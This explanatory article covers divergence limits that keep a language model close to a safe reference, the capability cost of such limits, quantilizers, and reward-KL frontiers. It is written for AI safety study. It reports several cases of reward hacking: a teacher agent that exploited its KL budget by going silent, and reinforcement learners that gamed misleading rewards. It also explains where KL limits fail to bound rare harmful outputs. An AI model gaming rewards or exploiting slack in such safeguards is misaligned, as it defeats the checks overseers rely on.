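# The capability cost of keeping a model's outputs close to a safe reference: information-theoretic bounds and measured alignment taxes

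## What does it mean to keep a model close to a safe reference, and what counts as capability lost?

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and draws one according to those probabilities. Developers can make such a model safer by, for example, training it on examples of good conduct, filtering its answers, or monitoring it with a second program. Other methods constrain the probabilities directly. The developer chooses a model that they trust not to produce a particular harm, and requires the deployed model's probabilities to stay close to that model's. If the trusted model almost never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, a model that stays close enough to it will almost never give them either.

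The trusted model is the safe reference, in a narrow sense of "safe". *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the reference avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that it deserves trust in every respect. It may well know little or reason poorly. The capable model is the one the developer would use if there were no safety constraint. It is capable in part because it answers differently from a weaker model, so requiring it to stay close to the reference reduces its capability. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how much one thing reveals about another, gives lower limits on that loss. These limits hold for every training method, including those not yet invented.

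### Models as probability distributions

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution, for each prompt, over token sequences of limited length. Researchers also call such a distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and reward.

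The definition leaves out the model's weights, its training data and any reasoning behind an answer. This loses detail, but it also makes the limits general. They apply to fine-tuning, prompting and output filtering alike, because each results in a distribution over answers.

### Three measures of closeness

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, yes and no. The reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5, while the deployed model gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. How far apart are the two distributions?

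The commonest measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For each answer, divide the deployed model's probability by the reference's and take the natural logarithm. Then average these log ratios over the deployed model's own answers. With π for the deployed model and ρ for the reference:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / ρ(y)]

In the yes–no case this is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Cohen and colleagues interpret the number as how much evidence an observer would expect to gain, from the deployed model's answers, that they came from the deployed model and not from the reference. The order of the two models matters, because averaging over the reference's answers instead gives 0.51 nats in the same case. The literature on language models uses both versions.

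Max-divergence, or Rényi divergence of infinite order, is the largest log ratio rather than the average. Here it is ln(1.8), about 0.59 nats. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use it to limit how often a model reproduces protected text. They find it attractive because, if the max-divergence is at most K nats, each output is at most e^K times as probable as under the reference, and summing over outputs gives the same bound for any set of them. (Vyas and colleagues count in bits, so their factor is 2^K.) The KL divergence is then also at most K, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control*, because an average of log ratios cannot exceed the largest of them.

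An earlier version of this idea in AI safety is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in *New paper* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions that an ordinary base distribution would produce, rather than taking the best action it can find. Each action is then at most ten times as probable as under the base distribution, so the expected harm from the quantilizer's actions is at most ten times the base distribution's.

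Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any one event, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It does not take into account the ratio between those probabilities.

The three measures look more or less interchangeable in the yes–no case, but they differ when a bad output is rare. Suppose the reference gives such an output one time in 10,000, the deployed model gives it one time in 100, and both give the same harmless answer the rest of the time.

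| | Yes–no case (yes rises from 0.5 to 0.9) | Rare case (bad output rises from 0.0001 to 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.368 nats | 0.036 nats |
| Max-divergence | 0.588 nats | 4.605 nats |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.0099 |

The bad output has become a hundred times more likely, but only the max-divergence is large. The total variation distance is close to zero. The KL divergence is also small, a tenth of its value in the yes–no case, because the deployed model gives the bad output so rarely that the large log ratio adds little to the average.

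Limiting total variation from the reference fails as a safeguard when the danger is extreme reward-seeking, because the actions that become more probable are the ones the limit was meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues consider a system that maximises an imperfect reward within such a limit. They prove that the only actions to become more probable than under the reference are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

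KL divergence does better because an output that the reference never gives has an infinite log ratio, so any finite KL limit keeps its probability at zero. For outputs that are rare but possible under the reference, a KL limit guarantees less than a max-divergence limit of the same size. Vyas and colleagues derive a similar bound on events from KL divergence only by also assuming that the log ratio is seldom far from its average, whereas in the rare case above it is very far from it.

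### What the budget covers

The divergence budget, K, is the largest divergence the developer will accept between the deployed model and the reference. A value of K is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it covers.

Length is one reason, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (the chain rule). He et al. use this to divide a whole-answer budget into token budgets that sum to no more than K. It also means that per-token limits are looser than they look. A limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 20 nats over a 200-token answer. If the limit is on max-divergence, a harmful answer of that length could become e^20, or about 485 million, times likelier.

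Cohen and colleagues trained an agent that exploited such slack. The agent played the teacher in a chat. They rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies and limited its total KL divergence from an open base model, Mixtral, to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because silence from the student counts as neutral and reliably earns a reward of 0.5. It used most of the 20 nats in the first few turns to switch to silence. After that, the base model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent made the switch only some of the time.

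The researchers then lengthened the chat without changing the total divergence budget, which lowered the divergence per token. Empty replies became no rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more common. Cohen and colleagues conclude that practitioners should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. They kept only six training runs, but the mechanism does not depend on the details of the chat. The model uses some of its budget to switch to a new behavior, then continues that behavior with little further divergence.

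Vyas and colleagues require their limit to hold on every prompt separately. A developer could instead limit the average over prompts, as Prinster and colleagues do for risk, requiring the expected loss over the prompts that arrive to stay below a chosen tolerance. But a low average still allows a large divergence on rare prompts. An average of 0.01 nats, for example, could come from 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and none on the others, and an attacker who can choose the prompt will choose that one.

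A limit on the averaged distribution is weaker still, because it compares the models only after pooling their answers to all prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the reference answers each yes or no with equal probability. A deployed model that always answers yes to one prompt and no to the other produces the same pool, half yes and half no. The pooled divergence is zero, but the KL divergence on each prompt is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

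Those 0.69 nats are the mutual information between prompt and answer, or how much one reveals about the other on average. For any reference that ignores the prompt, the average per-prompt KL divergence equals the mutual information plus the pooled KL divergence. *MIFLOW* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, is motivated by the two related penalties, one comparing a policy with a fixed reference and the other with the policy's own pooled distribution of actions.

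### Utility, capability cost and alignment tax

Utility is whatever the user wants from the model, expressed as a number, such as the probability of solving a task or an expected reward. Write U(π) for the utility of a model π. The capability cost at budget K is then

C(K) = U(capable model) − max U(π),

where the maximum runs over every distribution π within K of the safe reference, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. A lower bound on cost is therefore the same thing as an upper bound on utility. Say the capable model scores 0.9, and a theorem shows that nothing within the budget can score above 0.6. The capability cost is at least 0.3, and anyone who proves that the cost is at least 0.3 has proved the ceiling of 0.6. Experiments work from the other side. A developer who builds a model within the budget that scores 0.5 has shown that the cost is at most 0.4, and a better method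 may bring that figure down.

The alignment tax is the measured loss of capability from alignment, which need not be the smallest loss possible. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, were early to use the phrase, for the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the model's score on general evaluations before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning models and counts no tax if the reasoning score stays the same or rises.

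Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls this kind of loss a performance tax, and separates it from the expense of developing an aligned model and from the delay before deployment. Leike prefers to measure it in computing power rather than benchmark points. If the aligned model can match its unaligned predecessor only by making two attempts at every question and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computation per answer, and the tax is 100%.

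Terminology is not settled. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, uses "capability cost" for the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target, and equates it with the alignment tax. Fixing the target is useful because a tax is hard to compare with others unless its safety level is stated. But the two quantities are worth distinguishing, because a tax comes from a particular training run and includes the effects of that run's mistakes. Sun and colleagues list data curation, badly specified objectives, the calibration of refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks as possible contributors, all of which better engineering could improve. The tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores.

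In one special case, the alignment tax cannot be smaller than the capability cost. This holds when the capable model is the base model from which alignment training starts, the trained model ends up within the budget, and utility is the benchmark score. The trained model is then one of the candidates over which the maximum is taken, so it cannot score higher than the best candidate.

### A weak safe reference or a capable base model

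Some papers treat closeness to a reference as a limit on capability, while others treat it as a way to protect capability. The two groups mostly use different references.

If the reference is safe but weak, staying close to it limits capability. He and colleagues, for instance, use a weak reference, a small model trained on openly licensed text, alongside a model with nearly forty times as many parameters. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that under a strong KL constraint, reinforcement learning mainly reweights answers already accessible under the reference rather than searching freely for new ones. The argument concerns ordinary base models, but it applies more strongly to a reference that seldom solves the task. Cohen and colleagues likewise think their own proposal could limit the potential of superhuman systems.

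When the reference is a capable base model, the risk is instead that alignment training will destroy skills the base model had. Staying close to the base model limits this loss. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that a model loses more of its old skills the further training moves it from the base model, as measured by KL divergence on prompts from the new task. Sun and colleagues list KL penalties among the common defences against the alignment tax, but regard them as soft constraints that still allow some forgetting.

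Staying close to a base model does not guarantee safety. A base model trained to imitate trustworthy people can still differ from them, and a small KL divergence between the trusted policy and the base model, and between the base model and the deployed model, does not guarantee a small one between the deployed model and the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example. The trusted policy never takes some bad action, but the base model takes it 0.5% of the time because its training did not fully rule the action out. The trusted policy's KL divergence from the base model is then about 0.005 nats. A deployed model that copies the base model exactly has zero KL divergence from the base model but infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy.

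A single penalty can both protect capability and limit it, since even a capable base model gets some answers wrong. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when every answer is either right or wrong, the KL divergence splits into three parts: a divergence between the two models' success probabilities, a divergence among right answers, and a divergence among wrong ones. The part for right answers preserves the variety of good solutions. The part for success probabilities ties the deployed model's success rate to the reference's, which helps when training would lower that rate but hurts when training would raise it. The paper also proves that, under a full KL penalty in either direction, the optimal policy's success probability stays below 1 whenever the reference is imperfect.

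### A running example

In a simple example, a question has 20 equally likely candidate answers, exactly one of which is right. The safe reference cannot tell the candidates apart, so it guesses uniformly and succeeds with probability 0.05. The capable model succeeds with probability 0.80. The reference also produces a harmful output, separate from the 20 candidates, with probability one in a million, which is too small to affect the 0.05 in practice. Utility is the probability of giving the right answer.

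With a budget of zero, the deployed model has to copy the reference, so the whole capability gap of 0.75 is lost. With an unlimited budget, no capability is lost, but nothing limits the probability of the harmful output. For any budget in between, we need to work out how much of the 0.75 the best possible method could recover and how much likelier the harmful output could become.

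## How much task success can a divergence budget allow?

The simplest limits on capability use only one fact about the safe reference, its success rate on the task. In the running example, the reference succeeds with probability 0.05 and the capable model with probability 0.80.

### The limit under max-divergence

Under a max-divergence budget of K nats, no event can become more than e^K times as probable as under the reference. Giving a right answer is one such event, so if the reference succeeds with probability p, then

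success rate of the deployed model ≤ e^K · p.

A budget of 1 nat lets the success rate rise by at most a factor of e, or about 2.72. In the running example, this limits success to 0.136, so the capability cost is at least 0.664. Reaching 0.80 requires a factor of 16, and therefore a budget of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. If the reference succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, reaching 0.80 would require a factor of 800 and a budget of 6.68 nats.

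### The limit under KL divergence

A KL limit restricts only the average log ratio, so a single output can become far more than e^K times as probable. The limit still restricts success because of the data-processing inequality. Applying the same fixed rule to the outputs of two models, such as a rule for grading them, cannot increase the divergence between the models. Intuitively, someone trying to work out which model wrote an answer learns no more from the answer's grade than from the answer itself. The inequality holds for Rényi divergences of every order, including KL and max-divergence, as van Erven and Harremoës show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012).

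Here the rule is to mark each answer right or wrong. After marking, each model is no more than a biased coin, which lands on "right" with probability p for the reference and a for the deployed model. The divergence between the two coins cannot exceed K:

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The left-hand side is the binary KL divergence. It is zero when a equals p and grows as a moves away from p, so the highest possible success rate is the largest a that satisfies the inequality. A computer can find this value quickly by trial, though no simple formula gives it. With p = 0.05 and a budget of 1 nat, a success rate of 0.5 is within the budget because it requires 0.83 nats, but a rate of 0.6 requires 1.14 nats and exceeds it. The highest possible success rate is about 0.556, and the capability cost is at least 0.244.

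A success rate of 0.80 requires 0.8 ln(16) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95) = 2.22 − 0.31 = 1.91 nats. This is less than the 2.77 nats needed under max-divergence because the log ratio of 2.77 applies only to the 80% of answers that are right. The wrong answers are rarer than under the reference, so their log ratio is negative and lowers the average further.

The two measures agree again when success is certain. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of restricting a distribution to the cases in which some event occurs. The divergence from the original distribution is then minus the logarithm of the event's original probability, whatever the order. A model that always answers correctly, and is otherwise like the reference, therefore needs a divergence of ln 20, or 3.00 nats, under either measure.

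A developer can sometimes reach these ceilings without knowing the right answer. Suppose the capable model gives the right answer with probability 0.80 and spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over the 19 wrong candidates. If the developer samples each answer from the capable model with probability 0.674 and from the reference otherwise, the mixture succeeds with probability 0.556 at a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference.

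But the capable model may be overconfident. Suppose it always gives the same answer to a given question, and its average success rate is still 0.80. Its KL divergence from the reference is then 3.00 nats on each question instead of 1.91. With 1 nat per question, the developer can raise the probability of the model's preferred answer only to 0.556. Since that answer is wrong for a fifth of the questions, average success is about 0.45. The inequality gives a ceiling for every possible model, but a developer relying on a fallible one may fall well below it.

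### How the price depends on difficulty

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, put the same inequality in a form that is easier to read. They study a training method that samples N answers to each mathematics problem, finds one that passes an automatic check, and trains the model to prefer it to one that fails. Suppose the model solves a problem about one time in N. Raising its success rate on that problem to η then requires a KL divergence of at least roughly

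η ln N − H(η),

where H(η) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η, and is never more than 0.69 nats. For N = 20 and η = 0.80 the formula gives 1.90 nats. The small remaining term that the formula leaves out brings this to the exact 1.91.

The required divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the difficulty. Each time the reference becomes ten times less likely to succeed, reaching a success rate of 0.80 takes another 1.84 nats. A reference that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need 5.03 nats. It is fifty times less likely to succeed than the reference in the running example and needs a larger budget, but not one fifty times larger.

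Rao and colleagues argue that such large shifts make training unstable, so sampling many answers in search of a rare success can be counterproductive. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 21.7 with two samples per problem and 20.7 with sixteen. Divergence may not be the only reason for the lower score. Human graders found that 28% of the answers accepted by the automatic checker were false positives on problems that needed two attempts, compared with 49% on problems that needed five to eight.

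These false positives matter for the bound too, because it applies to whatever event the developer measures. If the event is "passes the checker", the inequality limits how often answers pass, and a model could use its whole budget on wrong answers that pass.

### Why Pinsker's inequality is much looser

Many papers avoid solving for a by using Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance between two distributions to √(K/2). No event can change in probability by more than that distance, so

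success rate ≤ p + √(K/2).

Pinsker's inequality is convenient, but its bound on success can be well above the true maximum. With a budget of 1 nat, it allows a success rate of up to 0.757, while the true maximum is 0.556. The gap is proportionally larger for capability loss, where Pinsker's inequality implies a loss of at least 0.043 and the binary KL divergence implies at least 0.244.

| Budget (nats) | Highest success, KL (exact) | Highest success, KL (Pinsker) | Highest success, max-divergence |
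|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.274 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.550 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.757 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.821 | no limit | 0.369 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The allowance √(K/2) does not depend on the reference's success rate. It is accurate for small changes around a probability of 0.5, where a given change requires the least divergence. The same change requires more divergence near 0 or 1, and a weak reference's success rate is near 0 on any task hard enough to be of interest.

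For rare events, Pinsker's inequality can overstate the maximum probability a hundredfold. If an event has a probability of one in a million and the budget is 0.001 nats, the inequality allows the probability to rise to 2.2%, but the true maximum is 0.023%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version of Pinsker's inequality that is tighter at small probabilities. It also points out that solving the binary inequality numerically is always at least as tight as any of these bounds.

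Above 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality is useless for every event because its bound on total variation distance exceeds 1, the largest possible value. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality there, which limits the distance to √(1 − e^−K) and so always stays below 1. This helps little in the running example, where at 2 nats it allows a success rate of 0.98 and the true ceiling is 0.821. Both inequalities are weakened versions of the two-outcome calculation. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves both by first comparing KL divergence with total variation for biased coins.

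The looseness also matters when the developer wants a lower bound on success instead of an upper bound. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the data processing inequality and then Pinsker's inequality to bound how far a trained model's success rate can fall below that of a comparison model. For the chance of at least one right answer in several attempts, it multiplies the possible loss by the number of attempts.

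Suppose the comparison model succeeds half the time and its divergence from the trained model is 0.02 nats. Over ten attempts, the comparison model finds a right answer with probability 0.999. The bound subtracts ten times 0.1, or 1, from that probability, which leaves no guarantee. Solving the binary inequality for one attempt first shows that the trained model succeeds with probability at least 0.401 on that attempt, and so at least 0.994 over ten.

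Pinsker's inequality is still useful for quick estimates and for proving how a quantity scales. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, notes that it gives a square-root limit for any bounded reward. But when the reference model's success rate is known, there is little reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

### The same budget applied to harm

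These inequalities apply to harmful events as well as desirable ones. Substituting the reference's probability of harm, one in a million, for its success rate shows how likely the harmful output could become. The next table lists the smallest budget that allows each level of success and the highest probability of harm under that budget.

| Success rate | KL budget (nats) | Highest harm under that KL budget | Max-divergence budget (nats) | Highest harm under that max-divergence budget |
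|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30% | 0.69 | 0.0002% |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 8.0% | 2.30 | 0.0010% |
| 0.80 | 1.91 | 17% | 2.77 | 0.0016% |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 26% | 3.00 | 0.0020% |

Under max-divergence, the probability of a harmful output can grow by no more than the factor by which the developer needs to raise the success rate. Raising success from 0.05 to 0.80 takes a factor of 16, so a harmful output that starts at one in a million can reach 16 in a million. Under KL divergence, the same improvement needs fewer nats because the guarantee is weaker, and the harmful output could become about 170,000 times as likely. Even the 0.02 nats needed to double the success rate from 0.05 would allow it to become about 3,000 times as likely.

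Making the reference safer helps little under a KL budget. If its probability of harm fell from one in a million to one in a billion, the ceiling at 1.91 nats would fall only from 17% to 11%. Raising a very rare event's probability from p to a requires a divergence of roughly a ln(1/p) nats, so making the reference a thousand times safer adds only about 6.9 nats to the divergence needed to make the harm certain. Under a max-divergence budget, the same improvement would lower the deployed model's harm ceiling a thousandfold.

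The 17% figure is a worst case that cannot occur together with a success rate of 0.80. A model that reaches 0.80 with 1.91 nats of KL divergence uses its entire budget to do so. The probability of every output except the right answer must shrink by the same factor, so the harmful output falls to about 0.2 in a million. With a slightly larger budget of 2 nats, however, a model could succeed 80% of the time and still produce the harmful output about 1% of the time. Under a max-divergence budget of 2.77 nats, success and harm can reach their ceilings together, but the ceiling on harm is only 16 in a million.

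Whether a model would use the slack in this way depends on what its training rewards. If the harmful output earns no reward, training gives the model no incentive to produce it more often. The danger comes from a flawed reward that scores the harmful output above a right answer, or from an attacker who finds a prompt on which the trained model is more likely than the reference to produce the harmful output. A safety guarantee should cover such cases, and a KL limit of this size does not.

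The event bound that Vyas and colleagues derive from KL divergence is a partial remedy, but it adds a term for the probability that the log ratio is far from its average. For a harm with a probability of one in a million, that term would also have to be around one in a million or less. A developer would need to know a great deal about the model's rarest outputs to establish this, which is roughly the knowledge that a max-divergence limit requires.

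The trade-off also affects legitimate requests. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) considers companies that use a commercial model for advice and sometimes have good reason to want a recommendation that the model seldom gives. The reference here is the model's own behavior under a neutral prompt, and the budget is how far other prompts can move it. If the model favors one of two options 90% of the time, bringing it to an even split requires 0.51 nats. The requirement rises to 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%.

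Park describes flexibility and safety as drawing on the same budget, so a vendor that tightens the limit to prevent harmful recommendations also rules out some legitimate ones. Park compared versions of Llama before and after alignment training and found the aligned version much less able to change its recommendation when the context called for it. Park presents the thresholds as diagnostics, not as a description of how vendors constrain their models, so the experiments don't show that a KL limit causes this rigidity. But the same arithmetic applies to harmful outputs, and about 6.2 nats would be enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 50%.

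### Quantilizers: the best policy under a cap on probability ratios

Under a max-divergence budget of K, the policy with the highest utility assigns outputs e^K times their reference probability, in order from best to worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. The last output included may get only part of its allowance, and everything below it gets zero. No permitted policy can do better, because the top outputs are already as probable as the budget allows and any change would move probability to worse ones.

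This policy is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. A q-quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the reference's outputs, measured by probability, so a max-divergence budget of K nats corresponds to q = e^−K. Sampling from the best tenth requires a budget of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

In the running example, a budget of 1 nat lets the quantilizer sample from the best 36.8% of the reference's answers. This group includes all the right answers, which make up 5% of the reference's total, so the quantilizer succeeds with probability 5/36.8, or 0.136, the same ceiling as before. At 2.77 nats, it samples from the best 6.25% and succeeds with probability 5/6.25, or 0.80.

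Taylor's cost guarantee matters most when the utility function leaves something out, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose actions have a hidden cost that is never negative. The guarantee limits the system's expected cost to 1/q times the reference's, so the developer needs to know only that the reference's average cost is small, not which actions are costly.

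Taylor also proved that no other policy offers a better guarantee. If the entire hidden cost falls on the action whose probability a policy raises by the largest factor, t, the policy's expected cost is t times the reference's. A policy that takes an action the reference never takes has no guarantee, since that action could be arbitrarily costly. Among policies with the same largest factor, the quantilizer has the highest visible utility, as the post *When to use quantilization* explains. It therefore has the highest guaranteed total once the developer subtracts the worst possible hidden cost.

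The post argues that, when combining imitation with optimization, penalizing unusual actions does not by itself limit the worst-case cost. A system could score each action by its utility minus a penalty for being unusual, but it would still choose the single action with the best score. If the reference spreads its probability over a continuous range of actions, choosing any single one raises its probability by an unlimited factor, so the worst-case cost is also unlimited.

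Choosing a smaller q raises the visible utility of the chosen actions but also raises the limit on hidden cost, which is inversely proportional to q. If all the reference's actions are about equally useful, the developer gains nothing by departing from it, and plain imitation is best. Quantilizing is worthwhile when some actions are much better than average and the reference already takes them fairly often. This condition is hard for a weak reference to meet, because it may almost never produce a really good answer.

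The guarantee also requires the hidden part of the utility to consist mostly of costs. Carey shows that if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden costs, only exact imitation has a guarantee. The reference's average might then look acceptable only because rare, very large benefits offset its costs, and a quantilizer that dropped the beneficial actions would keep the costs. If hidden costs are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or imitation, depending on the numbers.

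Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the misleading reward in all three environments and did badly on the true objective. Quantilizers did better in all three. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat simple imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments.

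One of those two was a pinball game, the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. This result does not necessarily contradict the theorem, which limits losses but does not guarantee an improvement over the reference. Carey's quantilizers also only approximated the policy the theorem describes, because they were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

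### How budgets grow with length

A long answer does not necessarily need a large budget, because the ceilings depend on how often the reference succeeds at the whole task, not on how many tokens it writes. If the reference produces a correct two-page proof 5% of the time, 1.91 nats of KL divergence for the whole proof could be enough to raise that to 80%. The required budget grows when the deployed model has to get many separate things right, each of which the reference would usually get wrong.

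Suppose the model answers a hundred independent questions like the one in the running example. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergences of every order add up over independent decisions, so succeeding on 80% of the questions takes about 191 nats of KL divergence in total. Under max-divergence, allowing a factor of 16 on every question takes 277 nats.

To see what a model could do with 191 nats, consider that making an event certain requires a divergence equal to minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the reference. With a budget of K nats, a model can therefore make certain anything that the reference does with probability e^−K or more. Cohen and colleagues apply this to their experiment with the silent teacher. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a model with a budget of 10 nats can always produce a behavior that the reference produces in one conversation in 22,000. They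 doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats away from real teachers, although it was within 10 nats of the base model that imitates them.

A budget of 191 nats rules out only events with a probability below about one in 10^83. The reference has about a one in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful output at least once over a hundred questions, so 9.2 nats would be enough to make that certain.

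The developer could instead fix a small total budget for all hundred questions, but this gives up most of the success without restoring the protection. A total of 10 nats, or 0.1 per question, raises the highest possible average success rate from 0.05 to only 0.17, and a model could still be certain to cause harm somewhere in the run. Even a total of 1 nat, which allows an average success rate of at most 0.084, would permit a 16% chance of harm.

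A max-divergence limit on the whole run is no better, since 277 nats allows an output to be about 10^120 times as likely as under the reference. But a developer can apply the limit to each decision separately, whatever has happened before it. If no output on any question can be more than 16 times as likely as under the reference, the probability of harm is at most 16 in a million per question and 0.16% over a hundred questions, while success on each question can still reach 0.80. A KL limit of 1.91 nats per question does not keep harm this low, because it allows a 17% chance of harm on each question and near-certain harm by the end of the run.

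The 0.16% figure applies only if a single output does the damage. Some harms take several steps, each harmless alone. Suppose a harm requires ten particular actions in a row, and the reference takes each one with probability 1/16 when it has the chance. The reference then completes the sequence less than once in a trillion attempts. A deployed model that can raise the probability of each action by a factor of 16 could complete it every time without exceeding the limit on any single decision.

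According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in some situations, including repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the situations that follow, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the best policy. The extension requires assuming that costs are independent.

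## What is the best trade-off any alignment method can reach?

Marking answers right or wrong is too coarse for many tasks, because answers can differ by small degrees in quality or harmfulness. Developers often train a reward model, a second network that scores each answer numerically, and then try to raise the average score. The reward–KL frontier is the highest average reward that any model can reach at each KL divergence from the reference. The frontier depends on the full distribution of rewards among the reference's answers, and developers can estimate the frontier by sampling from the reference.

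The same mathematics applies whether the reference is a weak, safe model and the reward is for capability, or the reference is a capable base model and the reward is for safety. Most of the experiments concern the second case.

### The best policy reweights the reference

Take a reference ρ, a reward r and a positive number λ. Multiply the reference's probability for each answer by exp(r/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

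π_λ(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference's answers. A large λ leaves the reference almost unchanged, while a small λ moves most of the probability to the highest-scoring answers.

To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of this formula and average it over the answers of any policy π. After rearranging,

average reward of π = λ ln Z + λ KL(π‖ρ) − λ KL(π‖π_λ).

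The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at most λK for a policy within the budget. The third can only lower the reward, and is zero only if π is the reweighted policy π_λ. So if π_λ uses exactly K nats, every other policy within the budget has a lower reward. Lowering λ from a very large value towards zero traces out the whole frontier. λ is also the frontier's slope, so a small increase in the budget raises the best achievable reward by λ times that increase. Since λ falls as the budget grows, each extra nat adds less reward than the one before.

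The same equation implies that nearly optimal methods must produce nearly the same distribution, even if their code is very different. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that a method that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best reward must have a KL divergence of at most ε/λ from the reweighted policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/λ) as the evidence and the reweighted policy as the posterior. They also note that without a KL term, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer and loses the reference's variety, even if the reward is perfect.

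If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the frontier is the binary KL ceiling on success rates. In the running example, multiplying the weight of the right answer by 76 raises the success rate from 0.05 to 0.80, at the same KL divergence as before, 1.91 nats.

Suppose 60% of the reference's answers are useless, 30% are passable and 10% are good, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Let λ be 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, so that each extra point of reward doubles an answer's weight. Z is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6.

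| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Passable | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Good | 2 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.250 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.875, a gain of 0.375, and the KL divergence is 0.137 nats. No method can gain more at that divergence.

### The square-root limit

Training experiments had found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a regularity that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. Mroueh, with Apoorva Nitsure as co-author of the published version, showed that the square root is a ceiling. Suppose the reference's rewards are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then, for every policy within K nats of the reference,

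gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2K).

The proof starts from the equation above. Dropping its last term and subtracting the reference's average reward shows that the gain is at most λK + λ log E[exp((r − mean)/λ)], where E is the average over the reference's answers. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the logarithm is at most σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is at most λK + σ²/(2λ). This bound holds for every λ and is smallest at λ = σ/√(2K).

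With σ equal to 1, the gain is at most 1.41 for a budget of 1 nat and 2.83 for a budget of 4 nats, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the budget. A better algorithm cannot change this, because σ is determined by the reference and the reward. Mroueh also treats rewards with somewhat longer tails, for which the bound has an extra term proportional to K. A reference that occasionally produces outstanding answers therefore leaves more room for improvement than one with the same average and no outliers.

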